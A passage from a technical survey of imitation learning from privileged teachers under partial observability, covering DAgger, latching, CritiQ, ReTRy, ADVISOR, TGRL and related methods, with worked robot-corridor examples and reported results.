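With relabelling, the student itself makes the trip "went left, sensor reported blocked". The planner then labels 77% of these cases "right", because the left corridor is blocked in 80% of them. The student therefore learns the second row of the table instead of the first, without an explicit instruction to discount its own past choices.

Ortega and colleagues propose such a procedure, which they call counterfactual teaching. The student predicts the teacher's action and then takes its own action, which becomes part of the history. The loss depends only on the probability the student gave to the teacher's action. Ortega and colleagues note that the procedure resembles DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger was designed to cover unfamiliar states, and a student that could copy the teacher perfectly wouldn't need it for that. But when a hidden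 fact influences the teacher, a clone stays biased even with unlimited data and a network of any size.

The correction works only to the extent that the student chose the actions in the histories. Actions the teacher chose, in DAgger's first round or through the mixing weight, reveal the hidden fact, so their share of the data needs to become small. Song and colleagues avoid the problem in their theoretical analysis by making the last few actions before each label random.

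Recorded demonstrations can't be repaired in the same way. If the student picks "left" where the recording has "right", the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Splicing in another recording that begins with "left" doesn't help, because it may come from a day when the boxes were elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues stress that this remains true even if the recordings contain every possible sequence. Hiding past actions from the student doesn't solve the problem in general either. In the corridor game, a report of "blocked" is useless unless the student knows where it went, and a robot's earlier images often show what it did even when its actions are hidden.

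How much a student can gain from its history depends on the task. Swamy and colleagues assume that the hidden fact stays fixed, that a long enough history reveals it, and that the teacher can recover from early mistakes with little loss. Under these assumptions, a student trained on its own histories has an average shortfall per step, over a very long run, of at most the error that remains late in the run times a recoverability constant much like $u$, because early mistakes average out. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up errors from the whole run, and for some problems a clone does that badly even if its late error on the teacher's histories falls to zero.

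They tested this on two simulated running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. As in Bagnell's example, only the teacher knew the required speed, which changed from run to run. The HalfCheetah student could tell whether it was fast enough, and the Ant student learned the speed at step 200. Giving a clone the last five steps instead of one sharply lowered its reward on both robots. The DAgger students' reward did not fall sharply, and they eventually predicted the teacher's actions better with a history than without one. The experiment is stronger evidence that history harms clones than that it greatly helps DAgger, because five steps is a short memory and the clearest gain was in prediction error.

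### When the history leaves no doubt

A student trained on the right histories still averages over whatever uncertainty remains. Cai and colleagues prove that this averaging can hurt the student's performance even when every observation is informative. They measure informativeness with a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The observations predicted from two belief states must differ by at least $\gamma$ times the difference between the belief states. At $\gamma=1$ the observation reveals the state.

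Their counterexample has one step, two states and two actions. In the robot's terms, a lamp at the junction is always dark when the left corridor is open, and is lit with probability $\gamma$ when the right one is. The left corridor is open just often enough that a dark lamp leaves the odds even. Going left when left is open earns 1, going right when right is open earns a smaller amount $\epsilon$, and a wrong choice earns nothing. When the lamp is dark, the best student goes left and expects 1/2. The copy tosses a coin and expects $(1+\epsilon)/4$. Over all cases the copy loses at least

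$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\gamma)}{4}$$

compared with the best student. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the exact expected rewards are 0.37 for the best student and 0.22 for the copy. Unlimited data doesn't change this, and neither does the choice of who drives while collecting it.

Cai and colleagues therefore look for a condition that removes the doubt. Their deterministic filter condition requires that the true previous state, the student's last action and its new observation together leave only one possible current state. The first observation must also leave only one possible starting state. They prove that this is equivalent to a simpler requirement, that the full history always determines the current state. The belief state then puts all its probability on that state.

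The student's history can fully stand in for the missing information when the task has a known starting state and deterministic transitions, however poor the sensors are. It can also do so when no two states can produce the same observation, or when the last $k$ observations and actions determine the state, even if $k$ is unknown. It can't in the corridor game, because a sensor that is wrong 20% of the time never reveals the state with certainty.

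Under this condition, the number of training runs and the computing time needed for copying provably grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without access to the true states, a learner may need a number of runs that grows exponentially with $k$. While the simulator still reveals the states, a program learns a decoder, a function that computes the current state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. At deployment, the robot uses each decoded state to compute the next, and does what the teacher would do in the decoded state. If the decoder makes any mistake in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of runs, the robot loses at most $T\epsilon$ in total reward.

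Latching isn't a danger when the student's history of observations and actions leaves only one possible state, because the teacher's knowledge then adds nothing to that history.

This method had the highest average reward on each of eight sets of small random problems that met the condition, though often by less than the spread between problems. The problems had two or three states and runs of 5 or 10 steps. In a team of robots, each robot must be able to work out the state from its own information. Cai and colleagues prove that the problem can remain computationally intractable if the state can be determined only by pooling the whole team's information.

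### Nearly certain, or merely well informed

Images of a moving robot do not seem to fully meet the deterministic filter condition. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the full state of three simulated bodies from up to five consecutive images. Errors persisted throughout the runs and were largest at the start. For one body, the hardest quantity to predict was the turning speed of the left ankle, with an error of 0.82, and the easiest was the angle of the left elbow, with an error of 0.006, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. The images thus show posture much better than speed. Limited networks or data may explain part of the error, but in most robot tasks the student is probably well informed about the state without being certain of it.

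For such tasks, Song and colleagues separate two properties. Decodability error measures how uncertain the student remains after using its entire history:

$$\varepsilon_t^{\text{decode}}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_s b_t(s)\big]$$

If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1, a copy that acts on the exact belief state falls short of its teacher by at most twice the sum of these errors over the run. Belief contraction error measures the effect of forgetting earlier steps, as the average difference between the true belief state and one calculated from only the last $L$ steps, starting with no knowledge of the state. Reinforcement learning on a short window of images depends mainly on this error being low, because the window then works almost as well as the full history.

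A variation on the corridors example shows how much the contraction error and the decodability error can differ. Suppose somebody moves the boxes at random before every trip, and a sensor at the junction indicates the open corridor but is wrong 10% of the time. Old readings don't help on the current trip, so the contraction error from forgetting them is zero. The decodability error is 0.1 on every trip. A copy of the planner follows the sensor 90% of the time and picks the open corridor on $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of trips. Reinforcement learning would learn to follow the sensor every time, which gives 90%. A longer memory would not improve either policy. If the boxes stayed put, repeated readings would soon identify the open corridor and the copy would catch up.

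Song and colleagues make this precise in a model they call the perturbed Block MDP. At each step the observation identifies the state with probability $1-\delta$. With probability $\delta$ it can be anything, including an observation that points to the wrong state. With $S$ states, they prove that the contraction error is at most

$$2\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

For $\delta=0.01$ and 100 states, this is 0.45 for a window of three steps and 0.01 for six. It holds no matter how random the movements are, but decodability behaves differently.

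| | Movements without chance | Random movements |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction error | Shrinks with each extra step in the window, if $\delta<1/8$ | The same |
| Decodability error | Shrinks quickly as the run goes on | Can stay near $\delta$ at every step |
| Cost of copying, given a long enough window | Of order $\delta$ for the whole run | Can build up with the length of the run |

The last entry comes from a constructed problem in which no student, however long its window, can closely reproduce the teacher's runs. The mismatch between the student's runs and the teacher's grows in proportion to $\delta T$ until it reaches its maximum. This mismatch doesn't by itself prove that reward is lost, but the moving boxes example shows how reward can be lost too.

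### A walker, a dog and a humanoid

Song and colleagues then compared the methods on three standard simulated tasks: making a two-legged walker run, a dog walk, and a humanoid walk. The teacher learned by reinforcement learning from the true state, while the students saw the last three images. A third method learned by reinforcement learning from the images alone, with no privileged information. They repeated each experiment five times.

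When the motors did exactly what the policy commanded, DAgger performed best on all three tasks. It also learned faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the teacher's training time. Cloning kept up on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid. Some of DAgger's lead over cloning may come from extra data, since it had more training runs than the 2,000 used for cloning. Latching may also have contributed, but Song and colleagues consider this unclear because their students received past images without past actions.

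They also varied the length of the runs from 50 to 450 steps, rescaling the rewards so that longer runs didn't count for more. They divided each shortfall by the student's average error in predicting the teacher's actions, to separate the growth of errors from their initial size. The clone's shortfall grew strongly with run length, and DAgger's grew more weakly. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such growth in similar tasks, but their student had the same information as its teacher. This suggests that the growth comes more from what the student can't see than from a shortage of demonstrations. The two papers used different set-ups, though, so the comparison isn't controlled.

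The next experiment made the movements random by adding noise to every motor command, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. As the noise grew, reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger, and it outperformed DAgger at the higher levels. Using four images instead of two did not help DAgger. It sometimes helped reinforcement learning, but took more computing time. The theory predicts this pattern. If random movements keep creating new uncertainty, older images can't remove it, and a student that copies keeps averaging the actions of a teacher that has no uncertainty.

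The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Song and colleagues estimated the contraction error by comparing networks that saw two to five images with one that saw ten. The estimate fell only slightly with each extra image and hardly changed when they added motor noise. It was highest for the dog, where reinforcement learning came closest to the best result, so a builder can't use it to predict which method will work better on a new body. The noise was artificial, and none of the tasks required the student to seek information.

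### Training the teacher on unsteady motors

Uncertainty about the state does no harm if the teacher would act the same way in all the states that remain possible. Song and colleagues therefore define an action-prediction error,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\max_a \bar\mu(a\mid h_t)\big]$$

which is the lower bound on disagreement from the previous section, with the history in place of a single observation. For a deterministic teacher it never exceeds the decodability error, and it can be much smaller. It also depends on the teacher, so a builder can try to reduce it without giving the student better sensors.

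Song and colleagues train the teacher in a simulator with extra motor noise. If the planner is steering the delivery robot through a wide doorway with perfect motors, any line through the opening is equally good, so it may pass close to the left post from one starting point and close to the right post from another a few centimetres away. A student that can't tell these starting points apart would have to average the two paths. With unsteady motors, the planner has to keep clear of both posts, so it heads for the middle from either point, and the student no longer needs to know exactly where it started. Song and colleagues present a similar argument as a motivation and not as a theorem, since noise doesn't always make the teacher's actions at nearby points more alike. With too much noise, there may be no safe line left, and the teacher's choices may change abruptly between nearby points.

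One experiment trained teachers for the humanoid and the dog at five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5, then used DAgger to copy each one in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise had a lower action-prediction error than the one trained at 0.2, and their students earned more reward, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. This happened even though the teacher trained at 0.2 was the best prepared for that environment.

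Laskey and colleagues also used noise, but they used it to show a clone how to recover. DAgger students already train on the states they visit themselves, so the gain here must have a different source. One explanation that fits the results is that noise makes the teacher easier to copy. When Song and colleagues removed the noise from the student's environment, the benefit disappeared, and the teacher trained without noise was again the best one to copy.

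## Keeping the teacher but following it only where the student can

Song and colleagues could retrain their teacher because it was a neural network in a simulator. The delivery robot's planner is a fixed program that finds the best route on a map, and no amount of motor noise will make it send the robot to look down a corridor before choosing a route. Its builders can leave the planner as it is and use its labels only in some states, or let the student learn from rewards wherever the labels are no use.

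### Three drawers, three positions, four rooms

*Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using a fixed teacher on a simulated Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Depending on the task, the robot has to find an object in one of three drawers, push a block to one of three positions, or drive to one of four rooms, and only the teacher knows which one is right. The student keeps track of which places it has tried. The teacher goes straight to the right one, so it never demonstrates a search.

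Kim and colleagues propose two methods, CritiQ (Critical State Query) and ReTRy (Resetting to Teacher Recovery). They ran 100 test episodes per method on each task.

| Method | Drawers | Block | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 4 |
| DAgger | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reinforcement learning from reward alone | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| CritiQ | 78% | 100% or close | 100% or close |
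| ReTRy | 100% or close | 100% or close | 100% or close |

The cloned student picks one place, goes there and stops, so it succeeds as often as a random guess. DAgger started from the same student and added more labels, but did worse. The project page for *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* describes the DAgger student as oscillating between options.

### Why labels on the way cause dithering

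Suppose the robot starts at a central point five steps from each of three drawers, A, B and C. The object is equally likely to be in any of them. The student observes its own position and which drawers are open.

As in the Lighthouse, a cloned student picks one option at random and keeps going, but relabelling makes it waver between going on and turning back. In the state one step from the centre towards A, with no drawer open yet, every label from the teacher's own runs is "go on". When the student chooses the actions, a third of the labels in that state are "go on" and two thirds are "turn back".

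Once the student's own runs make up most of the data, the copy moves outwards with probability 1/3 and back with probability 2/3 at every point between the centre and a drawer. Let $h_j$ be the average number of steps that it takes to get from distance $j$ to distance $j+1$. A step in the wrong direction has to be made up, so

$$h_j = 1 + \tfrac23\,(h_{j-1}+h_j), \qquad h_0 = 1$$

The solution is $h_j = 2^{j+2}-3$. These values add up to $4(2^k-1)-3k$, the average number of steps the student needs to reach its first drawer if the drawers are $k$ steps away. For $k=5$ that is 109 steps instead of 5, and for $k=10$ it is 4,062. A student that always follows the most common label never opens a drawer, because it turns back after its first step every time.

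Labels given after the student opens a wrong drawer have the opposite effect. When A is open and empty, the teacher sends the student to B half the time and to C the other half. When A and B are both open, it always sends the student to C. A student that followed these labels and never turned back on the way to a drawer would find the object every time, opening two drawers and taking 15 steps on average. If it also learned from the labels given on the way to a drawer, the average would be about 132 steps.

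DAgger collects both sorts of label, mostly from the stretches between drawers, because a student that hesitates spends its time there.

### Does relabelling raise the unavoidable error?

Kim and colleagues explain DAgger's failure differently. They split the student's error rate into a part that comes from the limits of its network and a part $\delta$ that comes from aliasing, and they argue that $\delta$ grows with every round of relabelling. If each round adds $B$ labels to an aliased state $s$, and $n_t(s)$ is the number of labels there after round $t$, their inequality is

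$$\delta_t(s) \ge \delta_{t-1}(s) + \frac{B}{n_t(s)}$$

With equal rounds, $n_t(s)=tB$, so round $t$ adds at least $1/t$. The sum $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\dots$ grows without bound, but a student can't disagree with its teacher more than 100% of the time, so the inequality must be wrong.

The conflict at a state depends on the proportions of the labels there, not on their number, because the unavoidable error is one minus the share of the most common label. If the labels are split equally among three drawers, this error is 2/3 whether there are three hundred labels or three million.

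More labels can even reduce the unavoidable error. Consider again the state one step towards A. Suppose the first round contains only the teacher's runs, every later round contains only the student's, and each round adds the same number of labels to this state.

| Rounds so far | Labels that are "go on" | Unavoidable error | Minimum according to the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
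| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.40 | 1.93 |
| Very many | 33% | 0.33 | No limit |

The training error rises until the labels are evenly split, then falls as "turn back" becomes the majority. The student gets worse throughout because it turns back more and more often. Kim and colleagues are right that indiscriminate relabelling can ruin a student, but the damage comes from the actions the student learns from the labels, and it can go unnoticed while the training error falls.

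In practice, the training error may still rise over several rounds. Conflict at a rarely visited state shows up only after several visits, because it takes more than one label. And if the student dithers, states with conflicting labels make up a growing share of the data, which raises the average error even when the conflict at each state stays the same.

### Asking only after a wrong choice

CritiQ starts from a cloned student and lets it act, as DAgger does, but queries the teacher only in "critical" states, which the student reaches and the teacher's data don't cover. To find them, Kim and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to give high scores to states from the teacher's runs and low scores to states from the student's. When a state's score falls below a threshold, the teacher labels it. The student learns to match all the labels and to keep the average score of the states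 it visits high, so that it stays in states the data cover.

In the drawer example, the teacher's demonstrations include the state one step towards A. That state should have a high score, so the program doesn't query the teacher there and the label remains "go on". The score is low when the student stands in front of an empty open drawer, where the teacher's answer is useful.

The main version of the algorithm stores one label for each critical state. In a version described in an appendix, the teacher takes over at a chosen critical state and finishes the run, and the algorithm adds the entire path to the dataset. Every step towards B with A already open then comes from a run in which the object was in B, so the student learns to go to B without turning back. If the teacher only labelled the student's own steps on the way to B, half of the labels would be "turn back", and the dithering would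 return after the first drawer.

CritiQ therefore relies on the latching effect that Swamy and colleagues described. The student keeps going towards A because, in its data, a robot heads that way only when it knows the object is there. This misplaced confidence is harmless here because the student opens the drawer and finds out whether the object is there. It would do harm in the corridor game with the unreliable sensor, where the planner's trips often include "went left, sensor reported blocked". That history would look familiar, so CritiQ would not request a label and the student would go left again.

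Like any other way of choosing which states to label, CritiQ can't teach the student to press a button that the teacher never presses. In all three of Kim and colleagues' tasks, the student can find the answer by trying the options.

Kim and colleagues attribute the lower score on the drawers to small copying errors that build up during the long, precise movements, and to the discriminator picking some of the wrong states early in training. If it separates the two sets of runs too well, it flags too many states and brings back the conflicting labels, and if it separates them poorly, the queries come from states too far from the existing data.

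### Starting where the teacher recovered

In ReTRy, the student learns by reinforcement learning instead of copying the teacher's actions, and the teacher only supplies states for it to start from. The student first trains from states in the teacher's ordinary runs. The teacher then starts from states that the student reached and finishes the task, and the states along these recoveries join the pool of starting states. The two steps alternate, although in the drawer task Kim and colleagues collected new recoveries only twice during training.

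Reinforcement learning alone never solved the drawer task because random movements from the normal starting point almost never earn a reward. A run that starts with drawer A open and the gripper at B may be only a few steps from a reward. The teacher's recoveries can provide this starting state, which is missing from its ordinary runs because the teacher never opens a wrong drawer.

Kim and colleagues express this with a bound of $CT\epsilon$ on how far the student falls short of the best policy available to it. $C$ measures how badly the starting states match those that policy would visit. $C$ may be infinite if the starting states come only from the teacher's ordinary runs, but they argue that the recoveries keep it bounded.

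They then tried the drawer task on a real robot, with 12 episodes per method. ReTRy succeeded in all 12 and CritiQ in 8 (66%). With so few episodes, a robot with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times out of 12 in about one of every twenty such tests. Kim and colleagues suggest that CritiQ did worse than in simulation because real drawers move slightly differently, but the drop could easily be chance, since at its simulated rate CritiQ would have succeeded only about nine times.

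ReTRy takes longer to train than CritiQ. According to the project page, CritiQ reached a medium level of search in the drawer task within 100 minutes and then stopped improving. ReTRy needed about 400 minutes to reach that level and 500 to search thoroughly. It also needs a simulator that can start from any stored state, and Kim and colleagues expect it to work less well when there are many more places to search. They recommend CritiQ when the teacher is nearly optimal and training time is short, and ReTRy for long tasks or an imperfect teacher.

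### Query rules that save the expert's time

Other methods limit queries for a different reason, to save a human expert's time or keep the robot out of danger. SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho proposed in 2017 for simulated driving, trains a classifier to predict when the student's action will differ too much from the teacher's, and gives the teacher control in those states. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) compares several later rules for limiting queries.

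EnsembleDAgger trains several students at once. The expert takes over if the students disagree with one another or if their average action is too far from the expert's. The second test needs the expert's action at every step, so a human expert has to keep supplying actions even when the student is in control. LazyDAgger replaces this test with a classifier that predicts the difference between the two actions. It also sets a separate threshold for returning control, to keep control from switching back and forth too often. HG-DAgger leaves the decision to a person who watches the student and takes over when necessary.

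Biré and colleagues propose RND-DAgger, which decides when the expert should take over based only on how unfamiliar the state is. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers for the states in the training data, so its predictions are worse for unfamiliar states. The expert takes over when the prediction error exceeds a threshold, which Biré and colleagues set at twice the average error on the training data. The student regains control after the error has stayed below the threshold for a set number of steps in a row.

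The experiments tested the rules on a racing game, the simulated HalfCheetah and a maze, using a program as the expert and averaging results over eight runs. For LazyDAgger, they used a variant that compares the student's and expert's actions directly instead of predicting the difference.

| Method | Maze goals reached | Handovers, racing | Handovers, HalfCheetah | Handovers, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
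| LazyDAgger | 58% | 3,437 | 312 | 1,238 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 63% | 2,785 | 1,452 | 2,871 |
| RND-DAgger | 72% | 368 | 708 | 1,214 |

The three methods did about equally well at racing, completing 94% or 95% of laps, and the differences on HalfCheetah were within the spread between runs. RND-DAgger's clearest advantage was interrupting the expert far less often in the racing game. With a human expert, it did about as well as HG-DAgger for a similar number of demonstrations and took much less of the expert's time, because nobody had to watch the student drive.

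These experiments assume that the student and the expert see the same state, and Biré and colleagues leave partial observability to later work. The rules would behave very differently at the delivery robot's T-junction. A rule that compares actions would give the planner control on about half of all trips, no matter how long training lasted, because the student can never learn which way to go. The planner would then take the open corridor, so the student would rarely reach the boxes or learn to back away from them.

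RND-DAgger would not call the expert at the familiar junction, but it would once boxes filled the image. Its rule is nearly the same as CritiQ's, with a prediction error in place of the discriminator's score, and it also stores the expert's path from the moment of the call. It might therefore work well on the drawer search, although Biré and colleagues did not test it on that kind of task.

### A different weight for every state

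A student that also receives rewards can learn things the teacher never does. Developers often train the student by imitation first and switch to reinforcement learning later, but this makes learning harder in Poisoned Doors, because the student has to unlearn opening the doors without a code and then find the code by luck. ADVISOR, by Weihs and colleagues, uses both kinds of learning throughout training and sets the balance between them separately for each state.

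The loss to be minimised is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(s)\,L_{\text{copy}}(s) + (1-w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s)\,\big]$$

where $L_{\text{copy}}$ is the logarithmic imitation loss and $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The weight $w(s)$ should be near 1 where the student can follow the teacher and near 0 where it can't. To find out which is the case, Weihs and colleagues add a second output to the student's network, the auxiliary policy $\pi_{\text{aux}}$. It trains only by imitation and never controls the robot. The weight is then

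$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha D(\mu(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_{\text{aux}}(\cdot\mid f(s)))}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls.

If the teacher always picks a single action $a^*$, the formula simplifies to $w(s)=\pi_{\text{aux}}(a^*\mid f(s))^\alpha$. With $\alpha=4$, the weight is 0.96 in the middle of a corridor, where the auxiliary policy gives the planner's action a probability of 0.99, so the student mostly copies the planner. At the junction, the probability is 1/2 and the weight is 0.06, so the student learns almost entirely from rewards.

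The weight depends on the true state, so it can differ between two states that look the same to the student. Weihs and colleagues say this may be undesirable and describe alternatives that average over such states. But the difference helps in the case where the right-hand corridor is open on 90% of days. The weight is 0.66 on those days and 0.0001 on the others. Almost all the weight therefore falls on the label "right", and the student no longer goes left 10% of the time, as a plain copy would.

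Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on thirteen tasks: Poisoned Doors, a two-dimensional Lighthouse, eight grid tasks with lava or walls, and three larger ones. In two of the larger tasks, a simulated robot moves through realistic indoor scenes, to given coordinates in one and to an object of a given type in the other. In the third, several simulated agents with limited vision must cooperate. The table leaves out the grid results already mentioned. The figures for the indoor tasks are success rates and the others are rewards, with a maximum of 1.

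| Task | Reward only | Imitation only | Simple combinations | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
| Lava, light stays on for one step | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Walls, light stays on for one step | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Lava, teacher gives random advice near the goal | 0 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Walls, teacher gives random advice near the goal | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
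| Go to coordinates | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Find an object | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR scored perfectly in Poisoned Doors, even though learning from rewards alone never found the ten-symbol code. It probably succeeded by combining rewards with imitation. The auxiliary policy can't predict which door the teacher will choose, so the student learns that choice from rewards. If the student picks the coded door, it can easily copy the correct symbols from the teacher because they are the same in every game.

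In the dark grids, the auxiliary policy similarly can't predict the shortest path while the light is off, so the student is free to try other actions and discover the light switch. Once the light is on, the path is visible and the student learns by copying the teacher. The teacher's random advice near the goal is also unpredictable, so the student learns to ignore it, though Weihs and colleagues didn't design the method for bad teachers.

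The comparison on the small tasks was unusually thorough, testing 15 training methods with 50 settings each. But Weihs and colleagues designed several of these tasks to expose the imitation gap, so the indoor tasks are a better guide to ordinary use. On the indoor tasks, ADVISOR's advantage over training on reward alone was largest early on. After a tenth of the training, agents trained with ADVISOR found the object in 22.7% of trials, compared with 11.1% for agents trained on reward alone. By the end, the reward-only agents had a slightly higher success rate, though the ADVISOR agents still scored better on a measure that also accounts for route length.

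### When the student has to leave the teacher earlier

ADVISOR stops copying when the student can no longer predict the teacher. In the Tiger Door game, this happens too late, after the student has passed the turn to the button that reveals the goal. The student can follow the teacher perfectly down the corridor to the fork, so the weight on copying stays high all the way there.

Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, found this problem when they tested their own version of ADVISOR. It did no better than pure imitation on Tiger Door and a memory task, but it did well on lava grids and with a simulated four-legged robot. The light switch in Weihs and colleagues' grids didn't cause this problem because the student needs the switch in exactly the states where it can't follow the teacher.

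In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call an expert "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it earn more reward than any policy without that information could. They set out the conditions such an expert must meet for a student to learn its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. For experts that don't meet them, they propose ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower), in which a follower policy imitates the expert and an explorer policy also learns from rewards. They report that it outperformed several strong alternatives in small grid worlds and in Vizdoom, a 3D environment.

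Shenfeld and colleagues describe how this approach links the two policies. A network estimates $V(s)$, the total reward the follower can expect from state $s$ onwards, and the explorer's reward at each step becomes

$$r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward and $\gamma$ is a number close to 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The explorer thus gets a bonus for moving to a state from which the follower would do better.

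Suppose success at the delivery robot's junction earns a reward of 1, and take $\gamma=1$. The follower takes the open corridor half the time, so $V=1/2$. If the explorer moves to where it can see the boxes, and the follower has learned what to do once it sees them, $V$ rises to 1 and the explorer immediately gets a bonus of 1/2. If the explorer goes back to where it can't tell the corridors apart, it loses that bonus. Over an entire run, the bonuses add up to $V$ at the end minus $V$ at the start, so the explorer can't gain by going in circles. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged.

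Shenfeld and colleagues built a version of this method to compare with their own. The version they built learned more slowly than the methods that copy the teacher's actions directly, and its results varied from task to task. They had changed the underlying learning algorithm to make the comparison fair, so these results are only weak evidence against the original method.

### Comparing the student with one that has no teacher

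TGRL (Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning) measures during training how much the teacher's advice helps. It trains a main student $\pi$, which learns from rewards and from the teacher, alongside an auxiliary student $\pi_R$, which learns from rewards alone. The teacher's influence grows when the main student earns more than the auxiliary student and shrinks when the main student earns less.

In this subsection, let $J_R$ be the expected total reward, and let $J_I$ be a score for agreement with the teacher over a whole run. Shenfeld and colleagues look for the student that solves

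$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) + \alpha J_I(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_R(\pi) \ge J_R(\pi_R)$$

They enforce the condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, a number that acts as a penalty for breaking it. Adding the penalty term $\lambda\,(J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_R))$ and collecting the terms in $J_R(\pi)$ gives $(1+\lambda)J_R(\pi)+\alpha J_I(\pi)$, apart from a part that doesn't depend on $\pi$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ shows that the teacher's weight relative to the reward is $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$. After each round, with a small step size $\xi$,

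$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} - \xi\,\big[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R)\big]$$

When the main student is ahead, $\lambda$ falls and the teacher gets more weight, and when the student is behind, $\lambda$ rises. At $\lambda=9$, for example, the teacher has a tenth of its maximum weight.

Each student produces half of the training runs, and both learn from all of them. Sharing the runs matters because an auxiliary student that never gets any reward would make the condition meaningless. Shenfeld and colleagues found that performance was worse when each student learned only from its own runs.

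The hardest test was a simulated robot hand that had to turn a pen to a given orientation using only touch sensors and its own joint positions. The teacher knew the pen's exact position and speed. A student without this information has to run its fingers along the pen to find out how it is lying, which the teacher never needs to do. The success rates below are averages over 1,000 random starting positions and goals.

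| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 78% |
| TGRL student | 73% |
| Imitation only | 54% |
| Reward only | 47% |

The imitating student was 24 percentage points behind its teacher. Since another student with the same sensors reached 73%, missing information can account for at most 5 of those points, and the rest must come from the way the student learned. The teacher's weight started high and fell later in training. Every fixed weight Shenfeld and colleagues tried gave a worse final result.

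TGRL also works with bad teachers. On Tiger Door, its student succeeded every time even when the teacher succeeded in only 40% of runs. On a lava grid where training on reward alone never succeeded, the student succeeded every time with a perfect teacher and 65% of the time with a teacher that had a 40% success rate.

TGRL's main practical advantage is that the same settings worked on every task. COSIL, an earlier method that combines rewards with a teacher, is designed to keep the student at a chosen distance from the teacher. It matched TGRL on three of four tasks when Shenfeld and colleagues picked the best of eight distances for each task, but its average performance across all eight distances was much worse.

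TGRL still applies one weight to all states, so unlike ADVISOR, it can't copy the teacher in the corridor and ignore it at the junction. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas. They also warn that a student may have to perform worse before it improves. If it must move far from the teacher's behaviour before earning more reward, the comparison between the two students may keep pulling it back towards the teacher.

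### Using the full state without copying anyone

The asymmetric actor-critic uses privileged information but has no teacher to copy. The actor is the student, which sees only its own observations. The critic is a second network that receives the simulator's true state and estimates the future reward from taking a given action in that state. The student learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly. The critic is discarded after training.

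A student trained this way still has to act the same in all states that look the same to it, but it picks the action with the highest average value across those states, whereas a copy averages the teacher's choices. In Poisoned Doors with four doors, the three doors without a code have an average value of $-2/3$ each and entering the code is worth 1, so the coded door has the highest average value. Unlike the planner's costs in AggreVaTe, the critic's estimates have to be based on the student finishing the run with its own limited view. If the student has a memory, the critic also needs the student's history, because the student's later actions depend on what it remembers.

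This fits the early robotics experiment in which the DAgger student levelled off below a student trained on rewards. But the critic can't guide the student toward behavior the student has never tried. In Poisoned Doors, the student would still have to find the code by trial and error before the critic could learn its value.

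## Changing the teacher so that the student can follow it

An adaptive weight or a query rule works around an unhelpful teacher without changing it. Builders who can change the teacher can instead try to make it easier to copy, even if it then does the task less well.

Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for taking the open corridor at the T-junction and 0 for taking the blocked one, and looking down both corridors first reduces the reward by 0.1. The planner has the boxes on its map, so it goes straight to the open corridor and gets 1. The student that copies it can't tell which corridor is open, so it picks a corridor at random and gets 0.5 on average. A planner that always looked first would get only 0.9, but it would be a better teacher, because a student that copied it would see the boxes before choosing and also get 0.9.

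Let $J_R$ again be the expected total reward, and let $\bar\mu$ be the best copy of a teacher $\mu$. Ordinary training looks for the teacher with the highest $J_R(\mu)$. But the robot will run the copy, so the teacher should really solve

$$\max_\mu \; J_R(\bar\mu)$$

This is harder because the student learns an average of the teacher's actions, and the weights in that average depend on the student's own behaviour. Training the teacher on unsteady motors, as Song and colleagues did, helps only indirectly. Other methods explicitly account for the student when changing the teacher.

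### Judging the teacher's actions by the student's results

Warrington and colleagues work on this objective directly. Their method, A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger), trains a teacher network and a student network from scratch by repeating three steps.

1. The student drives, perhaps with some help from the teacher early on, and the computer records the states, histories, actions and rewards.
2. A reinforcement learning step changes the teacher so that its copy would earn more.
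3. The student trains to match the changed teacher on the recorded states, as in DAgger.

Only the second step is new. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the teacher's network, the step moves them in the direction

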